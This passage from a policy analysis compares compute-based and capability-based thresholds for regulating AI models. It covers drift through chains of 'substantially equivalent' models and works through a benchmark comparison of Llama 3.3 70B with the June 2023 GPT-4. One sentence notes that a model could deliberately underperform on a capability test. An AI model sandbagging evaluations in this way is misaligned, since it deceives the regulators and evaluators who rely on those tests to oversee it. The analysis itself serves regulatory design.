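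Regulators also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests and the finished service on secure hardware that can confirm the code and weights are the same. They warn that existing chips may not resist attack by a well-resourced government. For domestic rules, inspections and whistleblower protection would probably be enough in most cases. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Such testing would catch some of the abilities added later.

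### How small allowed differences add up

US regulators have compared new medical devices with earlier ones since 1976. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kinds of safety question. The manufacturer usually does not need to run a clinical trial.

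The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so a product can be many steps away from anything doctors tested thoroughly. A well-known case is the ASR XL, a metal hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010 after data from British patients showed that about one in eight needed another operation within five years. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's chain of claimed equivalence through 95 earlier devices. Each step could seem reasonable even though nobody had shown that the final combination of parts was safe.

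A chain of AI models could drift in the same way. Suppose a rule exempts any model less than 3 points above an approved one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each exempt model can serve as the reference for the next. After seven steps, the newest model could be almost 21 points above the first, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A developer that kept pace with the frontier could get there in a year and a half by releasing a new version every eleven weeks. Because developers try to make every version better, the differences would add up instead of partly canceling out as random ones would.

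The simplest remedy is to compare every new model with the original, fully tested reference, so that the margin applies to the total change. Regulators could also require a full assessment after a set number of steps or a set period, such as the six months in Anthropic's 2024 policy. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 draft guidance takes a weaker approach. It advises manufacturers to avoid predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) that have unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, which excludes devices with known problems but does not reduce the number of successive comparisons.

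AI models are also harder to compare than medical devices, because a hip implant has one intended use and a general-purpose model has thousands. A new model could be equivalent to its predecessor in every use the developer listed and still have a dangerous use that the predecessor lacked.

### Combining compute and capability

The main argument for capability-based rules is that harm depends on what a model can do, whatever it cost to train. McCandlish thinks regulators should consider capability and how much AI is speeding up AI research, as well as the size of a training run. He says relying on the 10^26 threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who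 wrote the law, considers its narrow scope a mistake.

The main argument against these rules is that the tests may not be good enough. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role policymakers expected them to play. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* adds that developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some limit, which is difficult once the model solves nearly all the available tests. This problem is worse for a moving reference than for a fixed one, because a moving reference always requires new and harder questions.

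Compute has practical advantages over test results. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator can prepare, whereas a capability test can begin only when there is a model to test. Deliberate underperformance on a test also doesn't change the amount of compute used in training. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could check a data center's records by rerunning part of the declared work, although they expect more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites to make violations harder to detect. McCandlish's figure of just under 10^26 FLOP suggests that any international agreement based on monitoring large data centers needs a much lower threshold. BackslashN worries that such agreements may already be failing if frontier models need so little compute, but the figure doesn't establish that, because training at that scale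 still takes thousands of advanced chips.

Compute therefore works better as a first filter than as the definition of a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations shaped SB 53, also favored combining compute with other measures. A proposed state ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, pairs criteria for a company's size with a separate capability requirement. The size criteria include training compute above 10^26 FLOP, which a commission could adjust. The EU's Act instead lets the European Commission designate a capable model that falls below the compute threshold.

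The most workable design would take something from each. A low compute line, reviewed every year, would decide which developers have to test their models. Small companies would be exempt unless the regulator had a specific reason for concern. Crossing the line would trigger only testing, so it would matter less if some harmless models were caught. The test would measure a named dangerous ability against a fixed reference score. Heavier duties would apply unless the developer showed, under settings chosen by an outside evaluator, that its model was below that score by more than the margin. The regulator would also need the power to test models below the compute line, because some of them will eventually reach the same score.

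## A worked case of GPT-4 and a cheaper successor

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in December 2024, scores about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per run, roughly 430 times as much as Llama, which cost about $0.0014. Because this comparison comes from a single benchmark, it doesn't establish that GPT-4's overall capability became 430 times cheaper.

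In each WeirdML task, the model writes a program that has to learn from a small, unfamiliar data set. One program must recognize shapes among scattered points, and another must predict who won a chess game from the list of moves. According to *WeirdML*, the benchmark's website, a run allows five submissions, and after each of the first four the model sees its program's output and accuracy. Only the best submission counts toward the run's score. Most models get five runs at each of 17 tasks.

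### Published scores for both models

Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* and *Llama 3.3 70B* have only a few tests in common. The table adds ECI scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026, GPT-4's MATH Level 5 score from Epoch AI's price data, and an MMLU score for Llama from LLM Stats' *GPT-4o vs Llama 3.3 70B Instruct Comparison*. "Missing" means none of these sources gives a score.

| Test | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Llama 3.3 70B | Source of the scores |
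|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, with interval | 121.73 (118.41 to 125.17) | 127.46 (125.24 to 131.89) | Epoch AI, from mixed set-ups |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 31% | 47% | Epoch AI |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 23% | 42% | Epoch AI |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 1% | 5% | Epoch AI |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82% | 86% | Epoch AI for GPT-4, LLM Stats for Llama |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 85% | Missing | Epoch AI |
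| SimpleQA (factual recall) | Missing | Missing | |
| WeirdML (programming) | Missing | 14% | Epoch AI |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Missing | 26% | Epoch AI |
| HumanEval (programming) | Missing (March version: 67%) | Missing | Epoch AI |

Other results narrow down GPT-4's missing WeirdML score. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, the first open-weight model to equal GPT-4 on the benchmark was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on the same day as Llama 3.1 70B. Epoch AI lists the 405B model at 21% and the 70B model at 9%, so GPT-4 probably scored in between. The ECI formula gives an estimate of about 13% for a model with GPT-4's index score, close to Llama 3.3 70B's 14%.

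A third column for a small model from 2026 would be nearly empty. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B has no ECI score in Epoch AI's table. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, scores 144.12, about 22 points above GPT-4. That gap is too large to count as a match, but it would easily support a claim that Qwen 3.5 Flash is at least as good overall.

### The comparison step by step

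The claim to test is that Llama 3.3 70B matches the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in general capability. WeirdML's developer used the June version because it was the earliest still available with a context window long enough for the tasks. The March version, which scores 125.82 on the ECI, would be harder to match.

A reasonable margin is 3 ECI points, which was about half a year of progress when GPT-4 was new, or 5 percentage points on a single test. Anyone choosing these margins now has already seen the scores, which makes the choice less convincing. On WeirdML, a margin of 5 percentage points would be too wide, because a drop from 14% to 9% is more than a third of the score and equals about 6 ECI points.

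The test conditions were only partly the same. WeirdML runs every model's programs on the same hardware with the same time limit, and Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond and the Mock AIME itself. However, Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, which may have lowered GPT-4's score if it followed instructions less reliably than Llama. The MMLU scores come from different sources, so a difference of a few points means little. For example, LLM Stats lists Llama at 50.5% on GPQA, while Epoch AI lists it at 47%. The June version of GPT-4 has probably been retired, so the tests it never took can't be run now.

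Several of the tests are too hard or too easy for at least one of the models. GPT-4's 31% on GPQA Diamond is only 6 points above guessing, both models score near zero on the Mock AIME, and MMLU scores are close to the practical ceiling. WeirdML is too hard for Llama. *WeirdML Benchmark*, which covers the original six tasks, reports an average of 23% for Llama, but the model did no better than guessing on four of them. Programs that crash or produce invalid output score zero, so matching scores at this level may show little more than that both models write working code about equally often.

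WeirdML also has few tasks. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini averaged 23.5% and 23.6% on the original six, but differed by up to 9 points on individual tasks. If the gap between Llama and GPT-4 varies as much from task to task, the 90% interval for their average gap over 17 tasks would be about ±2.7 points. Near a score of 14%, that is roughly ±3 ECI points, so even identical averages would barely establish a match. The intervals on WeirdML's website reflect only the variation between runs, not the choice of tasks.

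On the ECI, which combines scores from many benchmarks, Llama leads by 5.7 points. If the published intervals are 90% intervals and the two models' errors are independent, the 90% interval for the gap is about 1.0 to 10.5 points. The whole interval is above −3, so Llama passes a non-inferiority test. It fails the equivalence test because the interval extends well beyond +3.

The two models' ability profiles also differ. Llama leads GPT-4 by 16 points on GPQA Diamond and 19 on MATH Level 5, but apparently has no lead on WeirdML. A WeirdML score is a poor guide to other abilities, as Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. Its ECI score is only a point below Llama's, yet it scores 31% on WeirdML, more than twice Llama's score, and 38% on GPQA Diamond, 9 points below Llama's.

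The most important missing evidence is on factual recall, where cheap successors are usually weakest. A TriviaQA score for Llama would not help much, because the test barely separates strong models from weak ones. A Meta model from February 2023 scored 86% on it, one point above GPT-4, even though its ECI score was 18 points lower. Testers would need results for both models on a harder test such as SimpleQA.

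Contamination could have raised some of Llama's scores, including its score on GPQA, which is newer than GPT-4. But the 90% interval for the GPQA gap is about 8 to 24 points, so contamination would have to account for about 13 points of the gap for Llama to fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. Llama's 4-point lead on MMLU is much less reliable, because it may come from more training on multiple-choice questions. WeirdML is less exposed to contamination, because its developer has published details of only six tasks.

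### The price ratio

The ratio of 430 depends on an unusually low cost for Llama. At Epoch AI's blended price of $37.50 per million tokens, $0.60 buys about 16,000 GPT-4 tokens. LLM Stats lists two hosts offering Llama at $0.88 and $0.89 per million tokens. At those prices, 16,000 tokens would cost $0.014, ten times the reported $0.0014. A cheaper host, shorter answers or both could explain the difference. With equal token counts and the listed prices, the ratio is about 43.

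The yearly rate also depends on the end date. The cost analysis assigned Llama's price to its release date, 18 months after GPT-4's June version came out, but most of the WeirdML runs of open-weight models took place in mid-2025, two years after that version came out.

| Price ratio | Yearly fall over 18 months (factor) | Yearly fall over two years (factor) |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 60 | 21 |
| 43 | 13 | 7 |

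For the ratio of 430, the two-year figure is the better one, because sellers may have charged more for Llama when it was new.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence supports the claim that Llama 3.3 70B is at least about as capable overall as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and costs between a fortieth and a four-hundredth as much to run. The capability comparison is based mainly on the ECI, with a margin of 3 points. WeirdML adds a little support, but its main contribution is the lower cost estimate.

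The evidence does not support the claim that everything GPT-4 could do had become 430 times cheaper by the end of 2024. Nobody has shown that Llama matches GPT-4 on factual recall, and the price used to calculate the figure of 430 probably dates from 2025. Without question-by-question results, we also cannot tell how many tasks Llama would get wrong that GPT-4 got right.

### The same evidence under a capability rule

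Suppose a law regulates any model "at least as capable as GPT-4" and uses the ECI with a 3-point margin. The table shows the outcome with the burden of proof on each side in turn.

| Comparison | Gap in ECI points | 90% interval | Authorities must prove the match | Developer must prove a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4, June 2023 | +5.7 | +1.0 to +10.5 | Regulated | Regulated |
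| Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4, March 2023 | +1.6 | −5.2 to +8.5 | Not regulated | Regulated |
| Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4, June 2023 | −6.7 | −15.2 to +1.9 | Not regulated | Regulated |

The intervals are approximate, because the published ones are lopsided, but allowing for this does not change any of the six results.

The burden of proof determines the outcome for Llama 3.3 70B if the law refers to the March version of GPT-4, because that version's score is so uncertain, but it makes no difference if the law refers to the June version. A law that refers only to "GPT-4" doesn't specify which version applies.

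Llama 3.1 8B shows the drawback of putting the burden on developers. It is almost certainly weaker than GPT-4, but the law would still cover it because its own score is uncertain. Meta could probably escape regulation by paying for more tests, but a small developer might not be able to afford them.

Even a new edition of the index could change the result. On Epoch AI's more recent model pages, Llama 3.3 70B scores 126 and the March version of GPT-4 scores 122. If the uncertainty is the same as before, the lower end of the interval for the gap is about −3, which is at the margin. A law based on the index should therefore specify the edition.

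If a rule relied on a dangerous-capability test that GPT-4 had never taken, and nobody could run GPT-4 any longer, whoever had the burden of proof would lose. A threshold based on training compute would avoid this problem but give a different answer. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.3 70B took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold, while GPT-4 is above it.

### Checklist for judging someone else's claim

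A claim that fails some of these checks may still show that two models have similar scores on one test, which is sometimes all a reader needs.

- **Models:** Does the claim give the dated version of both models? Two versions sold under the same name can differ by more than the margin.
- **Meaning:** Does "matches" mean an equal score on one test, the same overall level, the same strengths and weaknesses, or the ability to replace the earlier model in a particular job?
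- **Margin:** How large a difference counts as "the same", and did the testers decide this before they saw the scores?
- **Precision:** Is the whole confidence interval inside the margin? For "at least as good", only the lower end matters. "No significant difference" is not enough.
- **Conditions:** Did both models have comparable prompts, tools, thinking time and numbers of attempts? If one score is an old published figure, are its settings known?
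- **Range:** Are both scores well above guessing and well below the highest achievable score? Can the test detect a model known to be weaker?
- **Links:** If the models took different tests, which benchmarks or models connect them? Do both scores come from the same edition of the scale?
- **Abilities:** Are there separate results for the abilities that matter, especially factual recall if the later model is small?
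- **Contamination:** Could the later model have trained on the questions or practiced on similar ones? How many points of inflation would overturn the result?
- **Selection:** How many other benchmarks, settings and candidate models did the testers try, and do they report those results?
- **Cost:** Is the price per token or per completed task? Which company charged it, and when?
- **Burden of proof:** Who has to prove the claim, and what happens if the evidence is missing?
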